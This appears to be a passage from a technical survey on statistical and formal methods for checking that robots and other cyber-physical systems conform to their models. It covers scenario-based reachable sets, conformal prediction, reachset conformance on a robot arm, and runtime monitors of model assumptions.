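Sampling avoids Lipschitz constants by giving up the claim to cover every trajectory. Devonport and Arcak (2020), in *Estimating Reachable Sets with Scenario Optimization*, draw N random combinations of starting state, input and disturbance, and record where the plant ends up each time. They then find the smallest ellipsoid that contains all N end states. This is scenario optimisation, which replaces a constraint on a probability with one constraint per sample. With confidence 1−δ, the ellipsoid contains a new end state with probability at least 1−ε if

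N ≥ (1/ε) × 1.582 × (ln(1/δ) + n(n+1)/2 + n)

The last two terms count the parameters of an ellipsoid in n dimensions. A more flexible shape can fit the samples more closely by chance, so it needs more samples. The plant's equations and the number of disturbances don't affect N.

Devonport and Arcak applied the method to a simulated exoskeleton that helps a person stand up in 3.5 s. The model has six states and 12 parameters that depend on the person's weight. With ε = 0.05 and δ = 10⁻⁹, the formula requires 1,510 simulations for a general ellipsoid and 1,036 for one aligned with the coordinate axes. In 46,052 further simulations, between 99.3% and 99.8% of end states fell inside each ellipsoid, above the required 95%.

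The 95% guarantee applies separately to each of three chosen moments. The guaranteed probability that a trajectory is inside all three ellipsoids is therefore only 85%, and there is no guarantee between those moments. The samples also represent many users, so if failures are concentrated at certain body weights, the 5% could be the same few people, whose trajectories are outside the set each time they stand up.

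A newer variant, described in *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), discards some of the most restrictive samples to get a smaller set and accounts for this in its probability bound. Another, in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method* (2025), tests the finished set on fresh samples, which allows the set to have a complicated shape. If 459 fresh trajectories all stay inside the set, engineers can make the same claim as for the 459 test stops in the braking example.

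### Conformal prediction with 99 trajectories

Conformal prediction turns the past errors of any predictor into a bound on its next error. Suppose a model predicts a drone's path, and engineers record its largest error on each of 99 flights that they didn't use to build the model. They take the 95th smallest of these calibration errors as the bound. If the next flight is exchangeable with the 99, meaning that every ordering of the 100 flights is equally likely, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds the bound only if it ranks among the top five, so the bound holds with probability at least 95%. This requires no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. But if the battery weakens from flight to flight, later errors tend to be larger, so the flights aren't exchangeable.

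The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 flights the engineers might have recorded. If the errors have a continuous distribution, the bound covers less than 95% of future flights for about 44% of such sets, and less than 90% for about 2.5%. Engineers who want assurance about their own calibration set can use the largest of the 99 errors as the bound instead. This bound covers at least 95% of future flights with 99.4% confidence.

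In *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference*, Hashemi, Qin and colleagues (2023) compute reachable sets for plants with no written equations. They train a surrogate neural network to predict a trajectory from its starting state. A network verifier then computes a set that contains the surrogate's predictions for all starting states, and conformal prediction determines how much to enlarge that set. The guarantee applies to whole trajectories, so errors at successive steps may depend on one another.

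The 2023 method bounds the error of each state at each step separately and adds up the failure probabilities. For a quadcopter with 12 states over 100 steps, it needs 1,200 bounds. If the bounds must together cover 99.99% of trajectories, each can have a failure probability of only about 1 in 12 million, so engineers would need at least 12 million calibration trajectories.

In *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024) instead scale the 1,200 errors and use only the largest from each trajectory, which leaves a single bound for which about 10,000 trajectories are enough. Their *PCA-DDReach* (2025) uses principal component analysis, which summarises correlated variables with fewer ones, to make this kind of analysis more scalable.

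### From simulator to hardware

The 2024 paper also addresses the sim-to-real gap. It uses calibration data from the simulator and assumes a limit on how much the distribution of real trajectories differs from the simulated one. If the total variation distance between the two is at most τ, a bound that holds with probability 95% in the simulator holds with probability at least 95% − τ on hardware. Engineers who need 80% on hardware with τ = 0.15 therefore calibrate for 95% in the simulator.

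In the experiments, the "real" system was the same simulator with more noise. For the quadcopter, the noise variance was 1.8 times the original in one test and 2.2 times in the other. The table shows how often the bound on the surrogate's error held.

| Simulated plant | Assumed τ | Target | Adjusted for the shift | Not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadcopter | 0.15 | 80% | 88.6% | 70.9% |
| Quadcopter | 0.25 | 70% | 80.5% | 49.6% |
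| Unstable oscillator | 0.225 | 77% | 95.9% | 55.7% |

The unadjusted bound missed its target every time. The quadcopter's unadjusted reachable set still contained all 10,000 test trajectories, because the network verifier had already made the set larger than necessary. The oscillator's unadjusted set contained only 56.5% of its test trajectories.

These results confirm the calculation for a known τ, but τ isn't known for a real machine. Hashemi and colleagues checked τ with 300,000 trajectories. At five seconds each, that many real quadcopter flights would take 17 days of continuous flying. A set of 99 real flights would take about eight minutes and could provide a bound without the simulator's distribution or τ.

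A steady modelling error can also make τ large. If the error scores follow a Gaussian distribution and hardware shifts them by two standard deviations, τ is 0.68. The guaranteed probability then falls from 95% to 27%, and the actual probability falls to about 36%.

### Changing the controller

Calibration errors depend on the closed loop that produced them. Suppose the model's error is 0.05x, as in the earlier scalar example, and the old controller keeps x within ±1, so all 99 calibration errors are at most 0.05. If a new controller keeps x between 1.5 and 2, every error is at least 0.075 and exceeds the old bound. The new run isn't exchangeable with the old ones, even though the plant and the model are the same.

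Adjusting for a shift doesn't help here because the old and new errors don't overlap, so τ equals 1 and the guarantee is empty. The adjustment could work for a smaller change, but engineers would need to bound τ before running the new controller.

Recalibrating on runs with the new controller restores the guarantee, but the machine has to make those runs before anyone has certified the controller. If engineers then adjust the controller, for example because the computed set touches an obstacle, they need fresh data again.

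Choosing the controller with the smallest error bound tends to select a bound that is small by luck, even if each controller has its own calibration runs. If engineers calibrate 20 equally good controllers on 99 runs each and choose this way, the chance that the chosen bound covers less than 90% of future runs is about 40%, compared with 2.5% for a controller chosen in advance. They can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5% failure probability among the 20 candidates, but each candidate then needs at least 399 runs.

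A matrix zonotope remains valid when the controller changes, because it describes the plant alone. Engineers only have to replace the set of commands and recompute the reachable set. The result still depends on the plant being linear and the noise staying within its bound wherever the new controller takes the plant. For a nonlinear plant, the recordings also have to cover the new region densely enough for the Lipschitz margin to be useful.

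## Testing whether a robot arm conforms to its model

A matrix zonotope replaces the engineers' plant model with recorded data. Engineers who have a physical model can instead keep it and use the recordings to calculate how much uncertainty to add to it. In *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems*, Liu, Schürmann and Althoff (2021) did this for a six-joint robot arm and designed its controllers in the same optimisation. Some of those controllers made the arm unstable, even though the models used to design them covered every measurement taken until then.

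### Reachset conformance

In each test m, engineers apply a known input from a known starting state and measure the output y_m(k) at every step k. The model is reachset conformant if

y_m(k) ∈ R_m(k) for every test m and every step k

where R_m(k) is the set of outputs that the model can reach at step k from the same start and under the same input. If these sets never touch an unsafe region, the measured outputs can't have touched it either.

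*Modeling and Identification for Formally Safe Human-Robot Interaction* (Liu, 2024), a dissertation that includes the arm study, calls this relation necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties. It is necessary because an engineer may declare any output unsafe, including one that the hardware can reach but the model can't. A proof that the model avoids that output would be correct, but the hardware could still reach it.

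### Finding the smallest sets that cover the data

The arm, a Schunk LWA-4P, measures only the angle of each joint. A central computer reads the angles and sends motor commands every 4 ms. It also calculates the torques needed to cancel gravity and the coupling between joints, so that each joint ideally behaves like the sliding mass of the earlier sections. With angle q, angular velocity r and commanded acceleration u, the model of one joint is

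q′ = r + w₁

r′ = u + w₂

y = q + v

The disturbances w₁ and w₂ and the sensor error v have to account for everything the cancellation misses. Their bounds are the unknowns.

Because the model is linear, Liu and colleagues could take each measurement and subtract the output the model predicts without disturbances. The remaining deviation depends only on w₁, w₂ and v, so the reachable set at step k is the same for every test, whatever the arm's motion. The optimisation searches for the bounds that make these sets as small as possible while still containing all the measured deviations.

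Take a simplified joint that should stand still. Its angle follows q(k+1) = q(k) + w(k), with |w| ≤ α and |v| ≤ β, so after k steps the measured angle can deviate by up to kα + β. Suppose the largest deviations in any test are 0.3° after one step, 0.4° after two and 0.5° after three. The bounds then have to satisfy

α + β ≥ 0.3, 2α + β ≥ 0.4 and 3α + β ≥ 0.5

Sensor error alone could explain the data if β = 0.5°, and disturbance alone could if α = 0.3°. Minimising the total size of the three sets, 6α + 3β, gives α = 0.1° and β = 0.2°, which matches all three deviations exactly. This solution attributes the part of the deviation that grows with time to the disturbance and the constant part to sensor error.

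With more states, each facet of a reachable zonotope adds one such inequality per measurement, and the problem remains a linear programme. Liu and colleagues recorded just over 33 minutes of random motions and started a new test at every sampling instant, which gave 497,880 tests per joint. The computation still took only seconds. An error in the estimated starting velocity also enlarges the bounds, because w and v must account for it.

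They compared six models of each joint. The simplest contain only the equations above, in continuous time (R−) or sampled time (R+). Others add the observer that estimates the velocity (RO− and RO+), a delay of one sample in each direction (RD+), or both (ROD+). For the first joint, the bound on the unexplained acceleration fell from 2.2 rad/s² in the simplest models to 0.76 rad/s² in the most detailed one. If a model omits the delay, a late response has to be counted as unexplained acceleration.

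### Designing the controller and the model together

The controller of each joint adds a correction to the desired acceleration:

u = desired acceleration + ω² × (angle error) + 2ζω × (velocity error)

A larger ω makes the joint react faster, and ζ sets the damping. Liu and colleagues searched for ω, ζ and the uncertainty bounds together. They minimised the size of the set in which the tracking error eventually stays, while requiring the model to cover all recorded data and the commands to stay within the motors' limits.

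Several combinations of bounds can cover the same data, as with the joint that stands still, and the search picks the one with the smallest guaranteed tracking error. This avoids needless caution but makes the result optimistic about any behaviour missing from the recordings. Liu and colleagues therefore tested each new controller on the arm. If the new measurements fitted the model, the design was finished. Otherwise they added the measurements to the data and repeated the search.

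For the fourth joint, the first round gave these results, with set sizes in the study's own measure:

| Model | Size of sets fitted to the data | ω (rad/s) | Predicted size of tracking-error set | Result on the arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R− | 0.0309 | 97 | 0.22 | unstable |
| R+ | 0.0309 | 74 | 0.30 | unstable |
| RO− | 0.0028 | 40 | 0.12 | unstable |
| RO+ | 0.0026 | 47 | 0.35 | unstable |
| RD+ | 0.0023 | 35 | 0.42 | new data fitted the model |
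| ROD+ | 0.0023 | 21 | 0.50 | new data fitted the model |

All four models that failed had smaller predicted tracking errors than the two that worked. They left out the delay, so they did not penalise fast reactions. A standard stability calculation without the observer shows that the R− gains make this joint unstable once the delay reaches about 7.4 ms, and a delay of one sample in each direction already adds up to 8 ms. With the ROD+ gains, the joint would remain stable up to a delay of about 31 ms.

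The problem didn't appear in the first recordings because the arm was running at ω = 20, where the delay has little effect and a modest acceleration bound covers it. At ω = 97, the same delay causes a growing oscillation that exceeds the bound. Engineers made the same mistake with the scalar loop when they measured its model error only within ±1. When Liu and colleagues added the unstable runs to the data, the bounds became so large that the search found no admissible controller.

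They point out that reachset conformance doesn't transfer stability from a model to a plant, and that their first tests hadn't excited the missing dynamics enough. Deliberately testing unstable behaviour could endanger the robot and its operator. They address this by starting from several models and discarding those that fail. ROD+ needed only one round for all six joints, while RD+ needed a second round for two of them.

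In a further experiment, they used RD+ and let the search choose the observer's gains as well. This reduced the second joint's predicted tracking-error set from 1.15, with ROD+ and hand-tuned observer gains, to 0.85. The sets for the other joints changed little. The search often stopped at a poor local solution, so they had to restart it from different values.

These experiments show that the procedure can detect a bad model, but they are weaker evidence that the final model covers the arm's behavior, because each check used a single validation trajectory.

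### What other conformance relations transfer

Reachset conformance compares the robot with its model at each instant separately, so it can miss changes between instants that the model rules out. Suppose a tool sits either 1 mm too far left or 1 mm too far right, and the model allows both positions but no change between them. The reachable set then contains both positions at every step. A real tool that jumps from one to the other would pass the test, even though one could prove that the tool in the model never moves 2 mm in one step.

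Trace conformance excludes this case because the model must reproduce each whole measured output sequence with one consistent choice of uncertainties. Simulation conformance also requires the model to reproduce the measured states. In *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026) fitted models for all three relations. For a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, the reachset-conformant models reproduced none of the unseen output sequences, while the trace-conformant models reproduced about 98% and 97% with sets of nearly the same size. Simulation conformance required wider sets, about 1.7 times as wide for the quadrotor.

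Some relations instead allow the hardware to differ from the model by a limited distance. Abbas, Mittelmann and Fainekos proposed closeness in time and value in 2014. Every output of one system must have a counterpart in the other that differs by at most ε in value and at most τ in time. The Skorokhod metric also allows for mismatches in both value and time. It stretches or compresses the time axis of one trajectory to match the other, without reversing the order of events. Deshmukh, Majumdar and Prabhu turned this metric into a practical conformance test in *Quantifying Conformance using the Skorokhod Metric* (2015).

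The order matters if, for example, a model's gripper closes once, moving from 1 (open) to 0 (closed), while the real gripper closes, springs fully open and closes again within the same 0.1 s. With τ = 0.1 s, every real position has an identical model position within 0.1 s of it, so the two count as close even for ε = 0. The Skorokhod metric matches the positions in order, which leaves a difference of at least 0.5.

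| Relation | Requirement on the hardware | Properties that transfer |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | each output lies in the model's reachable set at that step | outputs that the model can't reach stay unreached |
| Trace conformance | the model can produce the whole output sequence | also properties of sequences, such as "A always comes before B" |
| Simulation conformance | the model can produce the whole sequence of states and outputs | also properties of the states |
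| Closeness in time and value | each output has a model output within ε and τ, and vice versa | properties with limits loosened by ε and deadlines by τ |
| Skorokhod metric | outputs match within a set distance after an order-preserving change of timing | similarly loosened properties, with the order of events kept |

A bound on the distance between the real arm's behaviour and the model's makes it possible to convert a guarantee about the model into a weaker one about the hardware. Suppose one proof shows that the model's gripper always stays at least 0.5 m from a person, and another shows that the real gripper is always within 0.3 m of its modelled position at the same moment. The real gripper then stays at least 0.2 m from the person. If it can also run up to 0.1 s early or late, a person moving at 1 m/s could reduce that clearance by another 0.1 m, to 0.1 m. With the same position and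 timing errors, a proof that the model reaches a target within 5 s would show only that the real gripper comes within 0.3 m of the target within 5.1 s.

### What passing a test proves

A single measurement outside the reachable set refutes conformance, but no finite number of passed tests can prove it, because the arm may behave differently under an untried input. Althoff (2023), in *Checking and Establishing Reachset Conformance in CORA 2023*, therefore describes the aim as transferring verification results to "all previous observations" of the system.

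Passed tests can still support a statistical claim, as the 459 test stops did for the brakes. If a fraction p of all tests would fail, n independent tests all pass with probability (1−p)ⁿ. To support a failure rate below 1% at 95% confidence, 0.99ⁿ has to be at most 5%, so

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

This gives the 299 runs mentioned for the racing car. When the rate p is small, the number of tests is roughly 3/p, so showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million tests. If engineers decide in advance to allow one failure, supporting the 1% claim takes 473 tests instead of 299.

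The claim covers only tests drawn from the same distribution. If the gripper was empty in all 299 tests, they don't show how the arm moves with a 5 kg load. The tests must also be independent of each other and must not have been used to fit the model. The 497,880 tests of the Schunk arm meet neither condition. Neighbouring tests overlap almost completely, and the optimisation enlarged the sets until every test passed. If these tests were treated as independent and unused in fitting, 33 minutes of data on a single arm would support a failure rate below about six in a million.

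Lützow and colleagues show how to account for the fitting. If the optimisation adjusts d bounds on the basis of n independent tests, a new test conforms with probability at least 1 − d/(n+1) on average over the possible data sets. For a particular data set, the guarantee again has two levels:

P_data[ coverage ≥ 1−ε ] ≥ 1 − Σ C(n,i) εⁱ (1−ε)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to d−1

Here coverage is the probability that a new test conforms, and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i tests out of n. With one adjustable bound, the sum is just (1−ε)ⁿ, and the formula gives 299 tests again. With seven bounds, the same claim requires about 1,180 tests.

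The method was applied to recordings from a KUKA industrial robot, with 200 tests and seven adjustable bounds. The guaranteed average coverage was about 97%, and the trace-conformant models covered 98% of unseen tests. But all the tests were half-second windows from the same 34 smoothed trajectories, so these percentages don't measure how well the models would cover a new kind of motion.

### Larger and nonlinear models

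Liu and colleagues' method describes each reachable zonotope by its facets. This is practical for one joint at a time, but a six-dimensional zonotope with 30 generators can have 285,012 facets. Lützow and Althoff's *Scalable Reachset-Conformant Identification of Linear Systems* obtains the same optimal result without computing the facets. An optimiser can instead search for the zonotope coefficients λ that reproduce each measurement, and the number of these extra variables grows in proportion to the number of generators.

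Their later work, *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2026), extends the approach to nonlinear models. *Reachset Conformance and Automatic Model Adaptation for Hybrid Systems* covers models that combine continuous motion with discrete switching and adapts one such model to measurements from a real autonomous vehicle.

Trace conformance is the stricter relation, but it can be faster to fit than reachset conformance. With 200 tests of 20 steps each, Lützow and colleagues needed an average of 4.8 s to fit a trace-conformant quadrotor model and 98 s to fit a reachset-conformant one. Reachset conformance allows different disturbances to explain each step, so it needs a separate set of variables for every step, while trace conformance uses one set for the whole sequence.

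For nonlinear models, the method fits the bounds to a linear approximation and then adds enough uncertainty to cover the approximation error. On the KUKA arm, friction changes so steeply near zero velocity that the computed error bound sometimes grew without limit over several steps. For the quadrotor, the added uncertainty widened the simulation-conformant sets by 7 to 30%, depending on the size of the disturbances.

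### Conformance between random systems

If a plant's behaviour varies randomly, a bound that holds in every run may be too large to use or may not exist. In *Conformance Testing for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems*, Qin, Hashemi and colleagues (2023) instead estimate the distribution of the distance between two systems' trajectories from data, with tools such as conformal prediction. Suppose the modelled gripper keeps at least 0.5 m of clearance in at least 99% of runs, and the real gripper stays within 0.3 m of the modelled gripper's position in at least 95%. At most 6% of runs can violate either condition, so the real gripper keeps at least 0.2 m of clearance in at least 94%. The paper also defines a "non-conformance risk" for two random systems.

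In *Probabilistic Conformance for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), Wang, Bonakdarpoor and colleagues developed statistical tests for whether two random systems satisfy the same temporal-logic specifications. They compared the start-up times of a full and a simplified model of a Toyota powertrain, and the settling times of two lane-keeping controllers, one of them a neural network. If a simplified model passes the comparison with a full one, engineers are justified in using it in place of the full model, but they still have to test the full model against a car.

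### Measuring the gap on two mobile robots

In *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022) apply the zero-failure calculation once to a model and once to a controller. They define the sim-to-real gap as the largest distance, over all starting states and commands, between a robot's actual state after one model step and the state the model predicts. To estimate it, they drew random starts and commands and took the largest observed distance. A new sample exceeds this value only if it is worse than all the previous ones, so the zero-failure formula bounds how often that happens.

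The method was tested on small wheeled robots at the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. Both types of robot were modelled as a unicycle, which drives forwards or backwards and turns.

| | Robotarium | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Model step | 0.033 s | 0.1 s |
| Samples used to estimate the gap | 600 | 100 |
| Share of new samples within the gap, at 95% confidence | at least 99.5% | at least 97% |
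| Obstacles per scenario | 10 fixed, 3 moving | 5 fixed |
| Hardware runs with the final controller | 40, all successful | 10, all successful |

For the Robotarium, Akella and colleagues estimated the gap from the first 600 of 2,400 samples, and it covered more than 99.5% of the full set. They then added a random disturbance no larger than this gap to the unicycle model and simulated controllers in random scenarios until one passed. The paper reports 300 simulated runs in one place and 500 in another, but either number is enough to support a 99% success rate at 95% confidence.

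They tried at least ten controllers for each robot, which weakens that confidence. If ten controllers each had a true success rate just below 99%, the chance that at least one would pass all 299 runs would be about 40%. A check with 20,000 simulated scenarios supported the result for the controllers they chose.

The hardware results are encouraging but support much less than 99%. Forty successes rule out failure rates above about 7% at 95% confidence, and ten rule out only those above 26%, as for the racing car. The theorem about the gap doesn't justify the 99% figure either, because it covers one step at a time. A run can last 200 steps, and if each step independently has a 99.5% chance of staying within the gap, all 200 do so only 37% of the time.

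The simulation also draws a new disturbance at every step, so it doesn't represent a steady error, such as a robot that always veers slightly to the left. A worst-case proof would cover steady errors, but it would fail with a gap as large as the Robotarium's published value of 0.198. In one step, a command can move the model by at most 7 mm and turn it by at most 0.10 rad, which is too little to correct a worst-case disturbance of that size.

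The sim-to-real gap also depends on where engineers measure it. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (2022) reports that its method could distinguish environments by their gaps. A value measured on a laboratory floor therefore supports using a controller on that floor, but engineers would have to measure the gap again before relying on the controller on gravel or wet grass.

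## Monitoring model assumptions on a driving robot

A robot that passed its tests on a laboratory floor may later drive onto gravel. A runtime monitor checks whether the robot's behaviour still fits the assumptions of its proof. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) derives such monitors automatically from verified models. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) turns the monitors into machine code and runs them on a small wheeled robot.

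### From a verified model to a test on two measurements

The robot drives straight towards an obstacle at distance d. Its controller runs at least once every ε seconds. The controller can always choose to stop, and if d ≥ εV it can instead choose any speed v between 0 and the maximum V. In the plant model, the obstacle stands still, the distance shrinks at the rate v, and the robot stops instantly. The theorem prover KeYmaera X can show that d never falls below zero, because the robot covers at most εV before the controller runs again.

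To build a monitor, Mitsch and Platzer ask whether any run of the model leads from one measured state to the next. Searching for such a run while the robot drives would take too long, so the prover does most of the work in advance. It replaces the model's loop with a single pass, each choice with the conditions that permit it, and the differential equation with its solution. Only arithmetic remains. If d⁺ is the distance measured t seconds after d, the condition on the robot's motion is

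d⁺ = d − vt, with 0 ≤ t ≤ ε

A short argument shows that such a monitor is correct. Suppose the first state meets the starting conditions of the safety proof and every pair of consecutive measurements passes the test. Then one run of the model leads from the first measurement to the second, another from the second to the third, and so on. Joined together, these form a single run of the model, and the safety proof covers every run. The argument requires correct measurements but not the robot's true equations.

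A monitor that checked only whether d ≥ 0 would give no warning, because it would fail only after a collision.

### Two monitors and a fallback

Real sensor readings never match d − vt exactly, so Bohrer and colleagues use a looser condition for the plant:

d⁺ ≥ v(ε − t)

This requires only that enough distance remains for the rest of the permitted cycle. A second monitor checks each command before it reaches the motors. Unless the command is to stop, d must be at least εV and the speed must be between 0 and V.

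If a command fails this check, the software replaces it with v = 0, which the proof shows to be safe. An unverified program can therefore choose the speed. If the plant monitor's check fails, the proof no longer applies. The verified loop then ends and passes control to code supplied by the engineers, which can try to stop the robot but is not guaranteed to do so safely.

The looser condition also misses many departures from the model. On the robot, V was 25 cm/s and ε was 0.22 s. At top speed, after a cycle of 0.2 s, the plant monitor requires only 0.5 cm of remaining distance. If the obstacle jumped from 50 to 30 cm away in one cycle, the monitor would raise no alarm, although the model allows a change of only 5 cm. The jump does no harm by itself, because the controller's next decision uses the new distance. But if an obstacle keeps approaching, the first alarm may come when almost no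 distance is left.

VeriPhy also deals with the rounding errors that can undermine a proof. It encloses each quantity in an interval of 32-bit integers and treats a test as failed if the interval is too wide to decide it. A verified compiler then translates the program into machine code.

### Tests on the robot

The robot, a GoPiGo3, measured distance with a laser sensor whose readings could be off by 3 cm in either direction, and it needed about 2.5 cm to stop from top speed. The proof of the compiled program assumes exact readings and instant stops, so Bohrer and colleagues added a safety margin of about 3 cm, although the two errors could add up to 5.5 cm in the worst case.

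Each run started 75 cm from the obstacle, at a chosen speed of 10 to 25 cm/s. One controller behaved correctly, and a faulty one accelerated to top speed near the obstacle. Bohrer and colleagues tested sensor disturbances and a malicious obstacle only in simulation.

| Test | Setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct controller | robot and simulation | stopped before the obstacle |
| Faulty controller | robot and simulation | command check failed, fallback stopped the robot |
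| Approaching obstacle | robot | stopped before reaching it |
| Receding obstacle | robot | followed it and stopped close to its final position |
| Small sensor disturbance | simulation | plant monitor passed, robot stayed safe |
| Large disturbance or malicious obstacle | simulation | plant monitor failed, fallback engaged |

On the real robot, the fallback took over about 4.6 cm from the obstacle, and the robot stopped at about 2.6 cm. These runs support the command check. The evidence for the plant monitor is weaker, because the plotted hardware runs include a rejected command but no plant violation. The outcome of the simulated plant violations is also unclear, because the fallback kept the robot safe according to the text, but a figure caption describes collisions caused by the environment.

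Bohrer and colleagues report no excessive false alarms but give no rate. A plant monitor that fails only when hardly any distance remains should rarely raise a false alarm. Timing had a smaller margin, because control cycles took 180 to 220 ms and any cycle longer than 220 ms would have triggered an alarm.

The project page *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* lists a 2019 follow-up on ground robots that follow waypoints. It also describes later work that uses constructive hybrid games to make verified execution more robust and support more kinds of models.

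### Detection after the assumption has failed

Mitsch and Platzer show the detection delay in a simulated water tank whose controller runs every 2 s. An unexpected inflow of 0.05 per second began at 12 s, and the monitor detected it at the next check, at 14 s. By then the extra inflow had raised the level by 0.1, a tenth of the permitted maximum. The tank didn't overflow because the controller had already reduced the commanded inflow. At the largest inflow the model permits, the level would have exceeded the maximum by 0.1 before the monitor ran again.

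The same problem affects the vehicle that brakes for a wall. Suppose its proof assumes a braking rate between 4.5 and 5 m/s². If v and v⁺ are two speeds measured t seconds apart during braking, the monitor requires

v − 5t ≤ v⁺ ≤ v − 4.5t

According to the model, the vehicle needs at most 11.1 m to stop from 10 m/s, so under the proof it can start braking 11.5 m from the wall. The brakes actually deliver only 4 m/s². After 0.1 s the speed is 9.6 m/s, above the predicted maximum of 9.55 m/s, and an exact monitor raises the alarm at its first check. The vehicle now has 10.5 m left but needs 11.5 m to stop. A fallback that brakes fully cannot help because the brakes are already fully on, and the vehicle hits the wall at 2.8 m/s.

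A second, independent brake that adds 0.5 m/s² would prevent the collision, but only if it engages within 0.38 s of the start of braking. Sensor noise can use up that time. If each speed reading can be off by 0.05 m/s, the measured drop in speed can be off by 0.1 m/s. To avoid false alarms, the monitor has to accept any drop of at least 4.5t − 0.1, while the weak brakes can produce a measured drop of up to 4t + 0.1. Detection is certain only when

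4t + 0.1 < 4.5t − 0.1

which takes more than 0.4 s. With ten checks per second, the alarm may therefore come only at 0.5 s. If the vehicle starts braking at 11.7 m instead of 11.5 m, the second brake can still stop it in time.

This repaired design works for main brakes that deliver at least 4 m/s². At 3 m/s², the monitor is certain to raise the alarm within 0.2 s, but even with both brakes the vehicle then needs 12.6 m to stop and has only 9.8 m. Smaller errors take longer to detect but matter less. At 4.4 m/s², detection could take 2 s, but the vehicle would stop within 11.4 m even without the second brake.

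Mitsch and Platzer's prediction monitor addresses the delay by checking, before each command, whether the machine would stay safe until the next check under any deviation up to a given bound. They also show how to include sensor error and clock drift in the model, so that the monitor accepts any reading that permitted errors could explain. The guarantee still depends on those bounds, because no monitor can guarantee safety if the plant can deviate without limit between two checks.

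### Learning and switching between models

The command check doesn't depend on how the controller chooses its commands, so a learning program can replace the controller. The program can try any command, and the fallback replaces those that the model doesn't permit. Fulton and Platzer developed this approach for reinforcement learning in 2018 and 2019. They first used one verified model, then used several and discarded any that didn't match the observations.

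Suppose engineers have verified the braking vehicle under three models:

| Braking rate in the model | Latest point to brake from 10 m/s |
|---|---|
| 4.5 to 5 m/s² | 11.1 m |
| 3.5 to 4.5 m/s² | 14.3 m |
| 2.5 to 3.5 m/s² | 20 m |

At first any of the three models could be right, so the vehicle may take only actions that are safe under all of them. It has to start braking at least 20 m from the wall. If a short brake test farther away measures a deceleration of 4 m/s², accurate to within 0.2 m/s², only the middle model remains, and after returning to 10 m/s the vehicle may wait until it is 14.3 m from the wall to brake.

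Starting with the most optimistic model and switching after a contradiction would be unsafe. The vehicle would not brake hard until about 11 m, where the middle model can no longer guarantee a stop. Keeping all three models as candidates avoids this, but only if one of them is and remains correct. Brakes that deliver 2 m/s² would contradict all three, leaving the vehicle with no valid proof.

### False alarms and detection delay

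When noise has no firm bound, a monitor can accumulate evidence over many measurements. A common sequential test, the cumulative-sum test, updates a score at every step:

S(k) = max(0, S(k−1) + z(k) − 0.5)

Here z(k) is the model's prediction error divided by its usual standard deviation, and the monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold h. Random errors tend to cancel, while a persistent error keeps raising S.

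Suppose the errors are independent and Gaussian with mean 0, and a fault shifts the mean of z to 1. With ten checks per second, the usual approximations give these averages:

| Threshold h | Time to a false alarm | Detection delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 minutes | 1 s |
| 10 | 3.9 hours | 2 s |
| 15 | 24 days | 3 s |

Each extra second of delay makes false alarms about 150 times rarer. But a stop from 10 m/s at 4 m/s² takes only 2.5 s, so the test is better suited to detecting brakes that weaken over weeks, with one prediction error recorded per stop. With h = 5, it would then detect the shift after about ten stops on average. Errors that are correlated in time can cause many more false alarms than the table shows.

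### Combining confidence in several assumptions

A proof usually rests on several assumptions, each of which may need its own monitor. *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2021), which shares two authors with the racing-car work, describes monitors that each output a confidence between 0 and 1. The monitors are calibrated on recorded data so that an assumption given a confidence of 0.8 holds about 80% of the time. If safety requires two assumptions to hold, the simplest combined confidence is the product of the two values.

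The method was tested on two simulated systems with neural controllers. A mountain car has to build up speed in a valley to reach a hilltop within 110 steps, and in some runs the hill is steeper than assumed in the proof. An underwater vehicle has to stay between 10 and 50 m from a pipeline, and one of its fins can get stuck. For both systems, one monitor checks whether the state lies in the verified region, and the other checks whether recent measurements fit the plant model. For the car, the verified region also covers the sensor-noise parameters.

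The table gives the probability that a randomly chosen safe case receives a higher confidence than a randomly chosen unsafe one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Monitor | Mountain car, 2,002 runs | Underwater vehicle, 194 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Verified region only | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Plant model only | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Product of both | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| Bayesian combination | 0.76 | 0.92 |

The Bayesian combination needs data recorded from both monitors together, but engineers can calibrate each monitor separately if they combine the outputs by multiplying them. The assumptions were relevant to safety, since when they failed, the car reached the hilltop in time in only 18% of cases and the underwater vehicle stayed within its limits in only 6%. These results come from simulation, and the scores don't measure how early a warning arrives.

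The product of the two monitors' confidences can overstate the chance that both assumptions hold. Ruchkin and colleagues treat the two assumptions as independent once the combined confidence is known. Even then, with perfectly calibrated monitors, their theorem guarantees only a 25% chance that both assumptions hold when the product is 0.5. Without independence, the true probability can be zero. If the assumptions each hold half the time but never together, the product of the average confidences is still 0.25.

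Ruchkin and colleagues also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence during calibration. This worked for the underwater vehicle. For the mountain car, the plant-model monitor became more cautious on average but less cautious when its confidence was above 90%, where an error is most likely to go unnoticed. They suggest using such monitors for early warnings, not for final decisions about safety.

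### Assumptions that can't be checked in time

A vehicle doesn't brake while it cruises, so the monitor's test of the braking assumption passes whether or not the brakes are strong. An hour of cruising without alarms therefore doesn't make strong brakes more likely. Similarly, a stuck fin that limits how fast the underwater vehicle can turn may have no visible effect until the vehicle needs to turn sharply.

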